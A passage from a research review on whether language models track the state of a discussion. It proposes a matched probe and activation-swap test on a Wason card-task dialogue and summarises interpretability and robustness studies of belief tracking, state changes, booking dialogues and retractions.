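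A model may also choose a suitable reply just because it fits the topic. To prevent this, *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) withholds the conversation and gives models only a description of a speaker's mental state, from which they must choose what happened next. However, participants in a real conversation know what people have said so far. Yadav and colleagues call the task functional theory of mind, but the model only predicts other people's conversation and takes no part in it.

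Models can take shortcuts in live conversations too. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) point out in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that a model can produce grounding acts by repeating its partner's words, without any shared plan. In their test, a person and an AI have to solve a puzzle together, so success depends on whether they coordinate their actions.

### A matched test on the card task

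Researchers could combine these methods by changing one letter in Ines's objection. Ruth has said that there has to be a vowel behind the 4. If Ines replies that a K wouldn't break the rule, she gives a counterexample. If she says a U wouldn't break it, she is also right, but her remark is compatible with Ruth's reason. Ruth's reason is still wrong, though nobody in the dialogue has shown this yet.

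A third discussion tests whether the model is only reacting to the consonant. In it, Ruth has chosen A and 7, and Ines makes the K objection in the same words.

| Ruth's reason | Letter in Ines's objection | Does the reason still stand? | Reply that follows the reasoning | Reply if speakers just give in to objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the 4: "there has to be a vowel behind it" | K | No | Drops the 4 | Drops the 4 |
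| For the 4: "there has to be a vowel behind it" | U | Yes | Keeps the 4 | Drops the 4 |
| For the 7: "there can't be a vowel behind it" | K | Yes | Keeps the 7 | Drops the 7 |

To test the next turn, researchers can compare the probabilities of two replies, "OK, then I drop the 4" and "I'd still turn the 4":

$$D = \ln\frac{p(\text{drop} \mid K)}{p(\text{keep} \mid K)} - \ln\frac{p(\text{drop} \mid U)}{p(\text{keep} \mid U)}$$

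If dropping is three times as likely as keeping after the K, and the two are equally likely after the U, then $D = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If dropping is three times as likely as keeping after both, then $D = 0$, even though the model predicts the right reply to the K.

For the intervention, researchers need another discussion with different cards, such as one where Ruth has chosen E and 8 and a K has been used to refute her reason for the 8. They copy the activations at the full stop after Ines's objection from this discussion into the discussion of the 4 with the U. The model then completes the sentence "The choices of Ruth's that nobody has refuted are". "A and 4" would mean that the swap had no effect, and "E" would mean that the swap carried over a finished answer. "A" would mean that the swap carried over the fact that Ruth's disputed choice had lost its support, and that the model applied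 this fact to the cards in the discussion it was completing.

The swap could fail because the model attends back to the U and recomputes the state. Researchers should therefore repeat the swap with attention to the U blocked, and also block that attention without a swap to measure the effect of blocking alone.

If good prediction requires modelling the reasoning, a probe trained on other discussions should read all three correctly, the swap should produce "A", and $D$ should be well above zero. If the model relies on shortcuts, the probe may separate K from U but misread the discussion of the 7, and the swap should produce one of the other two answers. $D$ should be near zero if the model has learned that speakers give in to objections. $D$ could be high if the model has learned that consonants defeat reasons, but then it should also predict that Ruth drops the 7.

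For Fenoglio's argument, the more important test is to put the model in Ruth's place and have Tom ask it to defend its choice. A responsible speaker would give a relevant defence after the U and withdraw the choice after the K. The argument implies nothing about the probe or the swap.

### Confounds

A model may have memorized the task. Changing the letters and numbers does little to rule this out, because the solution to Wason's puzzle has the same form with any cards. The U discussion is a better test, since a model that only recalls the solution will predict that Ruth drops the 4 there too. The *DeliData* (2021) discussions are public, so a recent model may also have been trained on them.

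Using another model as the judge can bring back the shortcut the test is meant to detect, for example if the judge gives high marks to any reply that begins "good point". Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that the reliability of such judges is disputed. The matched test avoids the shortcut problem because it compares probabilities. For live conversations, researchers can compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with people's and check whether the judge can tell the K objection from the U objection.

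Later training can lower or raise a model's scores. An assistant trained to be agreeable may drop the 4 after any objection, even if its base model distinguished the two. A base model may do badly on direct questions because it doesn't answer in the required format. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the probabilities it gives to different continuations may still reveal the ability, so researchers should use the same measure at every stage of training. They should also keep the instructions and tools the same because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, these can change behaviour even when the model stays the same.

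Human groups often fail the card task as well. *DeliData* reports that 64% of groups did better after discussion than their members had done alone. A model that always gives the right answer may therefore represent human groups poorly. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) notes that the corpus records each person's answer before and after the discussion, so researchers can compare a model's answers with both.

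The comparison is fair only if the model gets the same version of the task. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) explains that the groups saw the traditional form with the abstract rule, not the easier one about drinking ages. The matched test also needs a human baseline, because some people would drop the 4 after hearing about the U, and a model that predicts human dialogue well should predict that.

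## Whether models represent and use the state of a conversation

Nobody has published the matched test on the card task. Researchers have instead looked for internal representations of simpler things that participants in a discussion must also track, such as who believes what and which of two values is current. Most of this work uses short stories and booking requests.

### Looking up a belief

Prakash and colleagues worked out how the assistant model Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes the cup contains.

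The model finds Carla's answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the jar and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup next to the coffee's own mark. This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks move to the last token of the prompt. Attention at that token finds the earlier word that carries the same marks and retrieves its mark, which amounts to "second drink".
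4. Using that mark, attention looks back at the story again and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the searches in steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model has two copies of the same mark, one beside the information that may be needed and one where that information is needed, and attention connects the two. They suggest that models learn to do this because, during training, a model can't determine in advance what information the rest of a text will require. Labeling information for later use takes less work than computing the answer to every possible question beforehand.

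The evidence comes from copying activations from one story into another. In the first story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned. In the other, the characters and objects came in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story at a layer after 56, the model output "tea". When they did so at a layer between 34 and 52, it output "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. So the middle layers held a reference to the drink's position, which the model had not yet turned into a specific drink.

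When the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know what is in the cup. The model creates another mark at the sentence about observing, and a later lookback uses a copy of that mark to bring information about Carla into the answer about Bob.

To test this, the researchers took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he could. Copying only the sentence about observing changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they copied both, as one would expect if two copies of a mark have to match. This lookback may retrieve Carla's order mark, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to tell.

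Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds, not how often. The researchers also analysed two other assistants, with 14 and 405 billion parameters. In these cases the models did more than match wording, because the marks worked the same way when the names and drinks changed.

A similar process could bind Ruth to the 4 and to the claim that it needs turning. But each character in these stories acts only once and nobody disagrees, whereas Ruth speaks three times and changes her mind.

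### Belief and reality

In the restaurant stories, a character either has a true belief or has no belief. Ruth's belief is false, so a model has to keep it separate from the facts to follow the discussion. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models do this. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the actual cup.

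They searched for small parts of the activations that change the answer when copied from one text to another, and found two kinds. The first, which they call the value slot, holds a colour but does not separate belief from reality. A slot that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real cup, and the second effect was on average 87% to 95% as large as the first in three base models.

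The second kind, which they call a router, lies at the end of the question and selects whose colour the model reads. When asked what colour the cup is, the models usually answer with the real colour, red. The researchers copied in part of the activations from a separate text about someone's belief that a different object was, for example, green. In every test case, the answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than "green". The copied part therefore selected the belief without encoding a colour.

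The model appears to rely on these parts during normal processing. In OLMo-2-7B, a base model, removing the belief router cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the separate reality router cut correct answers about the real cup from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

In one model, a probe at the colour words also distinguished colours in the clause about belief from those in the clause about reality with perfect accuracy. The router may use that information, but the value slot at the same words did not help distinguish the two.

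A model can fill the slot with a belief that the text states or with one that it has to infer, as when Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red afterwards. In the base models, a part of the activations that controlled one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other kind. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues connect this inference to the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found. The models they tested with 3 billion parameters did not reliably infer these beliefs, while those with 7 billion succeeded whichever painter came last.

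A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found that the same kind of router also handles paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A router trained on one kind of context also controlled the others, with an average transfer of 0.71 to 0.89 in three families of small models, where 1 would be full control. This matters for joint reasoning because objections often describe something that isn't the case. When Ines says "suppose there's a K behind it", the others have to consider a K without concluding that there is one.

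The companion study also used a rule that sent objects of each colour to a different person. One part of the activations controlled which colour the model reported, and another controlled which person it inferred from the colour. A swap that changes a model's report of what Ruth believes might therefore not change what it infers from her belief.

All of these texts follow a few templates, and nearly all the answers are colours. The inferred beliefs depend only on what a character saw. Ines has to infer Ruth's belief about a rule from the reason Ruth gives, and none of the experiments includes that kind of inference.

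### Belief heads during pre-training

The base models in these studies suggest that later training isn't necessary for a model to separate belief from reality. More direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text and released with saved versions from throughout training. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on other models. In one project, the system traced how Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, learned to handle beliefs.

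The texts in this project described someone with a false belief, such as that the 2026 World Cup final takes place in Los Angeles. The model then had to say either where the final really is (New Jersey) or where that person believes it is. The first question tests whether the model retains a fact it learned in training, and the second tests whether it can report a belief that conflicts with that fact.

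Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. Disabling one head in the fourth layer cut accuracy on the belief question from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the factual question stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the factual question from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief question to 100%. Disabling random heads changed little. The system found similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another model family with saved versions.

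Accuracy on the belief question was already high after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, while the ability to give the real location despite someone's false belief developed later and more gradually. As each ability improved, disabling its heads did more damage.

Copying could explain this order. The text states the person's belief, so the model can answer the belief question by copying the place name, but it has to avoid copying that name to answer the factual question. With the three factual heads disabled, the model seems to copy almost every time, which would explain why it got every belief question right and most factual ones wrong. The model seems to have learned from prediction alone, first to repeat what someone reportedly believes and later to recognize when it shouldn't. Separating a reported belief from a fact in this way requires less than inferring a belief from what someone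 saw, which the models with 3 billion parameters couldn't do reliably.

The figures also bear on the worry that structure of this kind contributes too little to the training loss for a model to learn it. Disabling the belief head raised the model's perplexity on general text from 7.96 to 8.05. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by

$$\ln\frac{8.05}{7.96} \approx 0.011$$

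Disabling the three factual heads raised the average loss by about 0.033. These heads probably have other functions, and the model may partly compensate when they are disabled, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much handling beliefs reduces the loss. Still, training produced heads that strongly affect the answers to these questions, even though they barely affect the average loss. In the earlier example of a single choice in a 100-token conversation, the possible reduction in loss was even smaller, less than 0.003.

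The system also strengthened the relevant heads while the model answered. This raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by a net 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt. So the model had some ability, which it didn't always use, to separate beliefs from facts.

### When the state changes

To follow a discussion, a model has to detect when someone takes back a claim. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler kind of change. Its texts list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved. At the end, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

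CodeLlama-13B seemed to collect information about a box when the text asked about it, rather than keep a running record of all seven boxes. At the last token of the question, probes for where each mentioned object was, whichever box the question named, were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, with chance at about 50%. The model also seemed to collect the relevant information all at once, rather than work through the changes in order from layer to layer.

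The theory of predictive belief states allows a transformer to delay computing the state of a conversation, but the delay makes that state harder to find. Suppose a probe at the end of Ines's objection finds no sign that Ruth's reason has failed. The model may compute this only when it has to predict Ruth's answer, or when someone asks about her reason. In the matched test, researchers should therefore probe those later points as well.

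Waiting until the end isn't a mistake in itself, but the models handled removals with a shortcut. When the text removes an object from a box, the model attaches a kind of tag to the object's name, which makes it less likely to name that object in any box. In the original texts this works, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations, and counted how often models wrongly left the object out:

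| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes a hat from Box 0, which has none | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. It worked less well in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

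This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that training produces rules that fit the usual cases and fail in unusual ones. The larger model avoided nearly all the errors in the third situation but still made many in the first. Similar cases arise in conversation. Ruth may give up the 4 while Tom still wants to turn it, or she may give it up and later choose it again. If a model attached the same kind of tag to withdrawn claims, it could treat the 4 as dropped by everyone for good. Nobody has tested whether models do this with claims.

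### Bookings and changes of mind

The most detailed evidence from conversations comes from booking dialogues. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight assistants with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. It used dialogues from MultiWOZ and SGD, two standard collections in which a user looks for services such as hotels, restaurants and trains. A user might ask for a cheap hotel in the north, ask about parking, and then switch to the centre. The assistant has to turn what the user currently wants into a database query.

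Here the conversational state consists of the active topic, the user's constraints, the information the user has asked for, and exact values such as "north". The researchers trained probes to read each part from the assistants' activations. The F1 score in the table falls if a probe misses items or reports wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the probe reads | Where it reads | Range across the eight models |
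|---|---|---|
| Active topic, such as hotels | Just before the model writes the query | F1 .926 to .976 |
| Constraints the user has set, such as area | Just before the query | F1 .752 to .808 |
| Information the user has asked for | Just before the query | F1 .662 to .802 |
| Exact value, such as "north" | Where the value appeared in the dialogue | Accuracy .961 to .993 |
| The same exact value | Just before the query, three turns later | Accuracy .182 to .313 |
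| The same exact value | After the query names the constraint, such as "area:" | Accuracy .618 to .942 |

Just before a model acts, then, a linear probe can read the outline of the request but few of the details. The details become readable once the model has to fill in a particular constraint. The result with the boxes was similar.

Old values also remain readable. In 304 cases where the user changed a value, probes could usually identify the old value at its original mention and the new one at its own. This is partly because later words can't change a transformer's activations at earlier ones. There was little evidence that the model marks one of the two values as current. On pairs that Dokme and Heck constructed, a probe just before the query identified the current value with an accuracy of .510 to .591, where chance is .5.

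The larger models nevertheless often chose correctly. The researchers tested each model on pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values, with only a final cue to show which one applied. Llama-70B was right about both dialogues in 72% of the pairs, compared with 3% for Qwen-7B. So the larger models can work out which value is current, even though the probe can't detect it at that point and more complex probes did no better.

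### Whether replaced values still matter

To test whether models use these earlier mentions, Dokme and Heck blocked attention to the words where a value had first appeared. Accuracy on the correct value fell from .473–.605 to .202–.239, while blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference. The probes for topics and constraints gave nearly the same results as before, so the models still represented the conversation's outline after losing the value.

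They then compared 214 pairs of dialogues for each model. Both dialogues in a pair contained the same value $v_1$ in the same place, and only a later remark determined whether it still applied or $v_2$ had replaced it. For each dialogue they measured how much blocking the mention of $v_1$ changed the model's preference for it:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{blocked}}(v_1)}{p_{\text{blocked}}(v_2)} - \ln\frac{p(v_1)}{p(v_2)}$$

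The average across the eight models was −14.66 when $v_1$ was current and −6.31 when $v_2$ had replaced it. The odds therefore fell by a factor of about 2.3 million in the first case and about 550 in the second. Blocking the only mention of a value should make that value less likely in either case, so the important result is the difference between the two averages. All eight models relied more on the same words when those words still applied. They therefore respond to whether a value is current, though this doesn't show how they keep track of it.

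The old value still influences models after it has been updated. Right after an update, every model depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. Some of this influence may be harmless, since a person who follows a change of plan also remembers the original plan, but some of it causes errors. Blocking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 queries (61%) in which Qwen-7B had used an outdated value, and 47 of 121 (39%) for Llama-8B. Blocking random or unrelated words corrected only 7% to 11%.

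### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Models also left constraints out of their queries. Qwen-7B did this 687 times. In 230 of these cases, the probe found no sign that the model represented the constraint. In 38, the probe detected the constraint, but a wrong value was more likely than the right one. In 197, the probe detected the constraint and the right value was at least as likely as any other, but the query included neither. The remaining 222 cases were unclear.

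The researchers added the name of the missing constraint (such as "area:") to the query and let the model fill in the value. This corrected 93% of the cases in which the model had seemed to have everything it needed, 48% of those with no sign of the constraint, and 13% of those with a wrong value. The order was the same for Llama-8B, but the rates were lower. The first group of cases is a conversational version of the gap between belief and action that Okcu and colleagues found.

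Dokme and Heck used these findings to build a controller that corrects the model's query before it reaches the database. A probe identifies the active constraints from the model's activations, and the controller adds or deletes constraints in the query to match. It uses fixed rules to extract their values from the user's words. In tests with five of the models and 1,000 simulated requests for each, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of successful tasks from 27.2% to 37.1%. The controller preserved 96.5% of the queries that were already correct, while a separately trained tracking model achieved the same task success but preserved only 65%.

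The probe accounts for only part of the improvement, because the rules for finding values in the text also help. When the researchers replayed recorded conversations with Qwen-7B, the full controller got 70.8% of queries exactly right, while versions without a genuine reading of the activations got at most 58.6%. On conversations written by people, the share of exactly correct queries rose by about 16 percentage points on average, roughly half the gain with simulated users. Still, a change that only makes better use of information already inside the model clearly improved its behavior.

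This supports part of the view that models represent the state of a conversation, and shows how unreliably they can use it. It is weaker evidence about where the ability comes from, since all eight models had further training after pretraining. The dialogues are also one-sided, because the user decides what they want and the assistant never has a reason to object.

*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations that are closer to joint work. Two people try to find each other in a building where neither can see the other's location, or look for differences between two pictures. The researchers wrote 400 questions that refer back indirectly to shared information, such as one about a sofa in the second house that one speaker visited. The model had to answer as the other speaker.

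People got 87.5% right in a validation study. None of the five models, which had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, scored above 58% on any type of question, even when given the whole dialogue. They did worst, scoring at most 40%, when a fact had become common ground only by implication. For example, someone who asks whether their partner's bathroom has a pink towel reveals that they have seen a bathroom with one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. But the results suggest that tracking what a user has requested is easier than tracking the common ground between two people.

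### From values to reasons

A booking changes because the user says so, but Ines defeats Ruth's reason for choosing the 4 rather than replacing the 4 with another card. Whether Ruth should then drop the 4 depends on whether anything else supports it. A model that keeps only the latest value for each constraint cannot represent how a choice depends on its reasons.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In its simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has both priority and the highest score. The model chooses B, and then the user withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice, but now because B has the highest score. In other versions of the task, another candidate has the highest score, so the choice should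 change.

Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters first chose correctly in almost every case. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Llama-3.1-8B kept the correct answer 91% of the time, while Qwen3-14B kept it only 17% of the time. When the models wrote a short explanation before answering, average accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same rose to 74.5%.

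Many models thus treated losing one reason for a conclusion as losing the conclusion itself. Some written explanations left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. This resembles the removal tag that Tang and colleagues found and could be the same mechanism, but nobody has checked.

Park and colleagues also blocked attention to test whether the models reused the original evidence. On the priority task, blocking the final token's attention to that evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, while blocking its attention to the model's earlier answer had almost no effect. The pattern didn't hold on three other sets of problems. The information could also have reached the answer through tokens they didn't block. These results therefore can't show whether the models store any information about which conclusion depends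 on which reason.

Training on the priority task raised five models' accuracy to about 99% for answers that should stay the same. On the three other sets of problems, the same training raised it by only 2 to 6 points on average. The models may have learned how the priority task works more than how to check what still supports a conclusion.

*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) looks directly at relations between statements. A model has to continue "Bob is hungry, so" with "he goes to the canteen", and "Bob is hungry, but" with "the canteen is closed". The researchers swapped activations between such pairs to find the connections inside GPT-2 medium that determine the choice. They covered 13 relations, including reason, result, contrast and concession. About 200 connections, a tiny fraction of the total, reproduced roughly 90% of the effect on average. Connections that an earlier study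 found for a different task, completing a sentence with the right name, reproduced about half.

But the researchers first had to train the model on this task, and even then it was right only about 80% of the time. The texts also aren't conversations, and a connecting word always signals the relation. In the card discussion, Ines's objection begins with "But suppose" whether she mentions a K or a U, though only the K defeats Ruth's reason. So Miao and Kan's findings about how a model responds to "but" don't establish that it can tell a good objection from a bad one.

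Most research on arguments between speakers does not examine a model's activations. *DeliData* and similar collections provide suitable conversations, but existing methods infer the structure of an argument from a model's written output. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) keeps a list of each speaker's commitments outside the model. After each turn, a model answers separate prompts about whether the speaker has added, conceded or withdrawn a claim, and a program updates the list.

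*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) identifies which arguments in a debate support or attack each other. When the researchers asked a model directly, it tended to rely on similar wording and made many mistakes. Nearly 18% of the attacks it reported were between arguments by the same author. When they also used the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, that share fell to about 7%. A model's probabilities can contain information about an argument that its direct answer leaves out, but they don't show how the model arrived at that information.

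*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses probes on persuasive conversations to detect whether the persuasion is working, which strategy the persuader is using, and the other speaker's personality. But nobody appears to have published a probe for whether one speaker's claim supports or defeats another's in a conversation, or an intervention to test whether a model uses that information. The closest studies examine pairs of sentences by a single author joined by a connecting word, and reasons that the user explicitly withdraws.

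Anyone who builds such a probe will also have to check that its readings keep the same meaning as the conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They then had the model read conversations in which an AI made unusual claims, for example that it was conscious. For questions related to the conversation, the probe's readings reversed, so it classified the false answers as true. Its readings for general science questions hardly changed.

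This happened even though the researchers had trained the probe to withstand a simpler reversal, in which the user tells the model to give the opposite of every real answer. It also happened when the model only read a conversation that another model had written. When two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting a role that the conversation suggests.

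In the card discussion, a probe that seems to detect whether the 4 needs turning might actually track the current speaker. Its output would be "yes" during Ruth's turns and "no" during Ines's, regardless of what the group had accepted. Researchers could check for this by applying the probe to the same claim at the end of several turns by different speakers, including turns in which the speaker talks about something else.

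## Whether performance survives changes in wording

A model that follows the inferences in a conversation should respond to edits that change those inferences and ignore the rest. In the card discussion, it should ignore the misspelling of "vowel" as "vowle" in Ruth's reason but respond to the change from K to U in Ines's objection.

### Small edits to a conversation

Vashistha and colleagues edited 500 conversations by hand and another 2,114 with the help of GPT-4 and simple editing programs. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the edit changes the reply from "he didn't" to "he did". Other edits change a number, turn "and" into "or", or add something that defies common sense, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when people clap.

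The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions that models answered correctly about the hand-prepared conversations. Robust accuracy again counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly.

| Model | Original | Altered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1 | 53.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on similar edits | 77.6 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
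| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5 | 72.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on similar edits | 87.8 | 79.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 80.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-3.5 did almost as well on the altered versions as on the originals, so its fall from 71.4% to 42.9% is weak evidence that small edits confuse it. The lower figure is how often it got an original and all its altered versions right. The reported percentages fit 98 originals with about four altered versions each. If the model made its mistakes at random, it would get all five versions right only about 18% of the time ($0.71^5$). The actual rate was more than twice that, so its mistakes cluster in particular conversations or questions.

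Many of GPT-3.5's errors are on questions about whether a speaker is sure of something, such as where the apples are. It was right in all 33 cases where the correct answer was no and wrong in all 57 where it was yes, so it apparently answered no every time. Those 57 mistakes are about two-fifths of its 145 errors on the hand-prepared items. This is a serious weakness in a model that has to follow a discussion, where it matters how firmly someone has made a claim, but it isn't sensitivity to wording.

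Most of the other models also leaned towards one answer. Llama-3.2-3B got 99% of the "no" items right but only 17% of the "yes" items. Training on the machine-made items raised its score on the "yes" items to 64%, which explains much of its improvement. The training items contained most of the kinds of edits used in the test, and training on them brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model without that training. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect practice with those kinds of edits.

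Vashistha and colleagues also switched off part of each layer of a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, one layer at a time. This raised accuracy for seven of the layers, and they conclude that those layers carry misleading signals or shortcuts. But Phi-3.5-mini answered "no" too often, so anything that made it answer "yes" more often could have raised its accuracy.

### Typos, paraphrases and extra turns

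These models date from 2023 and 2024. For newer ones, the best evidence on rewording comes from tests of general knowledge and reasoning rather than dialogues. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. It grouped the alterations by type and recorded how far accuracy fell under the most harmful one in each group.

Typos, spacing errors and similar word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters lost 9.3 points from the word-level changes, the same as GPT-5, so larger models aren't necessarily more robust to them.

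The figures overstate the typical loss because they use the worst alteration in each group. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by using standard language. Still, misspellings did more harm than paraphrases. A misspelling changes the tokens a model receives, so the model may fail at recognizing the word rather than at inference. Such losses are weak evidence of whether it can follow an argument.

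Spreading a problem over several turns makes it more like a discussion. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. When they presented the answer options one after another instead of all at once, accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average, and by 65% in some models. Larger models avoided some of these problems but had others more often.

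### Which part of a sentence a reply takes up

Suppose Ruth had said, "The 4, which must have a vowel behind it, needs turning." If Tom answers "No, that's not true", he is most naturally denying that the 4 needs turning, which is the main point of her sentence, or what linguists call its at-issue content. If he answers "Hey, wait a minute", he may be about to question the remark about the vowel. A listener has to work out which part of the sentence Tom is responding to in order to know which claim he is challenging.

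Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested whether language models are sensitive to this difference. They used 300 sentences such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. Have the model generate replies to each part, and keep the ten most probable ones for each.
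3. Put the original sentence back together.
4. Compare how probable the model finds each reply after the whole sentence.

With $n = 10$ replies to each part, there are 100 comparisons per sentence. The score is the share in which the reply to the main clause wins:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(r_i^{\text{main}}) > s(r_j^{\text{aside}})\big], \qquad s(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid U)}{|r|}$$

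Here $U$ is the whole sentence and $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the reply, so long replies aren't at a disadvantage. Since the model writes the replies, the result doesn't depend on whether the researchers picked wording the model is likely to produce.

A model might favour the main clause only because it comes last. To check this, Kim and Misra also used sentences such as "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", in which both parts are at issue. The ten models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, favoured the last part more strongly when the other part was an aside. This held when the two descriptions swapped places. The effect appeared in base models and was stronger in instruction-tuned versions. Model size made no notable difference.

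In another experiment, the replies began with either "No, that's not true" or "Hey, wait a minute". The second opening weakened the models' preference for the main clause, but only in sentences with an aside, as it would for a listener who understood the signal. The models still favoured the main clause, whereas people can use this opening to respond to the aside. Instruction tuning gave no particular advantage here.

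Tests of earlier models in 2022, using the same sentences, gave more mixed results. Those models also tended to prefer replies about the main clause, but they captured the wider pattern only weakly, and superficial features affected their choices. The earlier tests offered a fixed pair of replies, so the clearer result could be due to either the newer models or the new method. Both sets of tests cover one type of sentence and a single reply, but they show that models use more than the position of a phrase to determine what a reply is likely to be about.

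### From mental states to the next turn

Yadav and colleagues compared two tasks based on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and requests for charity donations. In the inference task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the best description of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much they trust the other person. In the forecasting task, the model sees only such descriptions and picks from four continuations, three of them written by GPT-4o. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of conversation, and guessing would score 25%.

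| Who answered | Inferring mental states | Forecasting the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| Mistral 24B | 61–74% | 5–8% |
| Lay participants | 24–32% | Not tested |
| Two experts, on 20 counselling items | Not tested | 100% and 80% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the 20 items the experts answered. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can identify mental states but can't use them to predict what people will do.

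There is reason to doubt this explanation. A model that couldn't use the descriptions at all should score about 25%, but most models scored well below that, so something was drawing them to the wrong options. In one item, the client wants to fit in with friends at parties. In the real continuation, the counsellor suggests that friends might like the client less without alcohol, and the client says that alcohol is "just there". In one of GPT-4o's invented continuations, the counsellor asks about peer pressure and the client answers, "Sometimes, yeah." Both continuations fit the description, but the invented one states the theme more plainly. The professional checkers also had more trouble recognizing the real continuations than rejecting the invented ones.

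When Yadav and colleagues gave the models the whole conversation as well as the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 28% to 65%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and Mistral 24B 16%, so missing context can't explain those two failures. When they replaced the invented continuations with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 92% to 95% on counselling and emotional support, and 62% on donations. A model can pass this easier version by matching topics, so a high score on it doesn't establish much.

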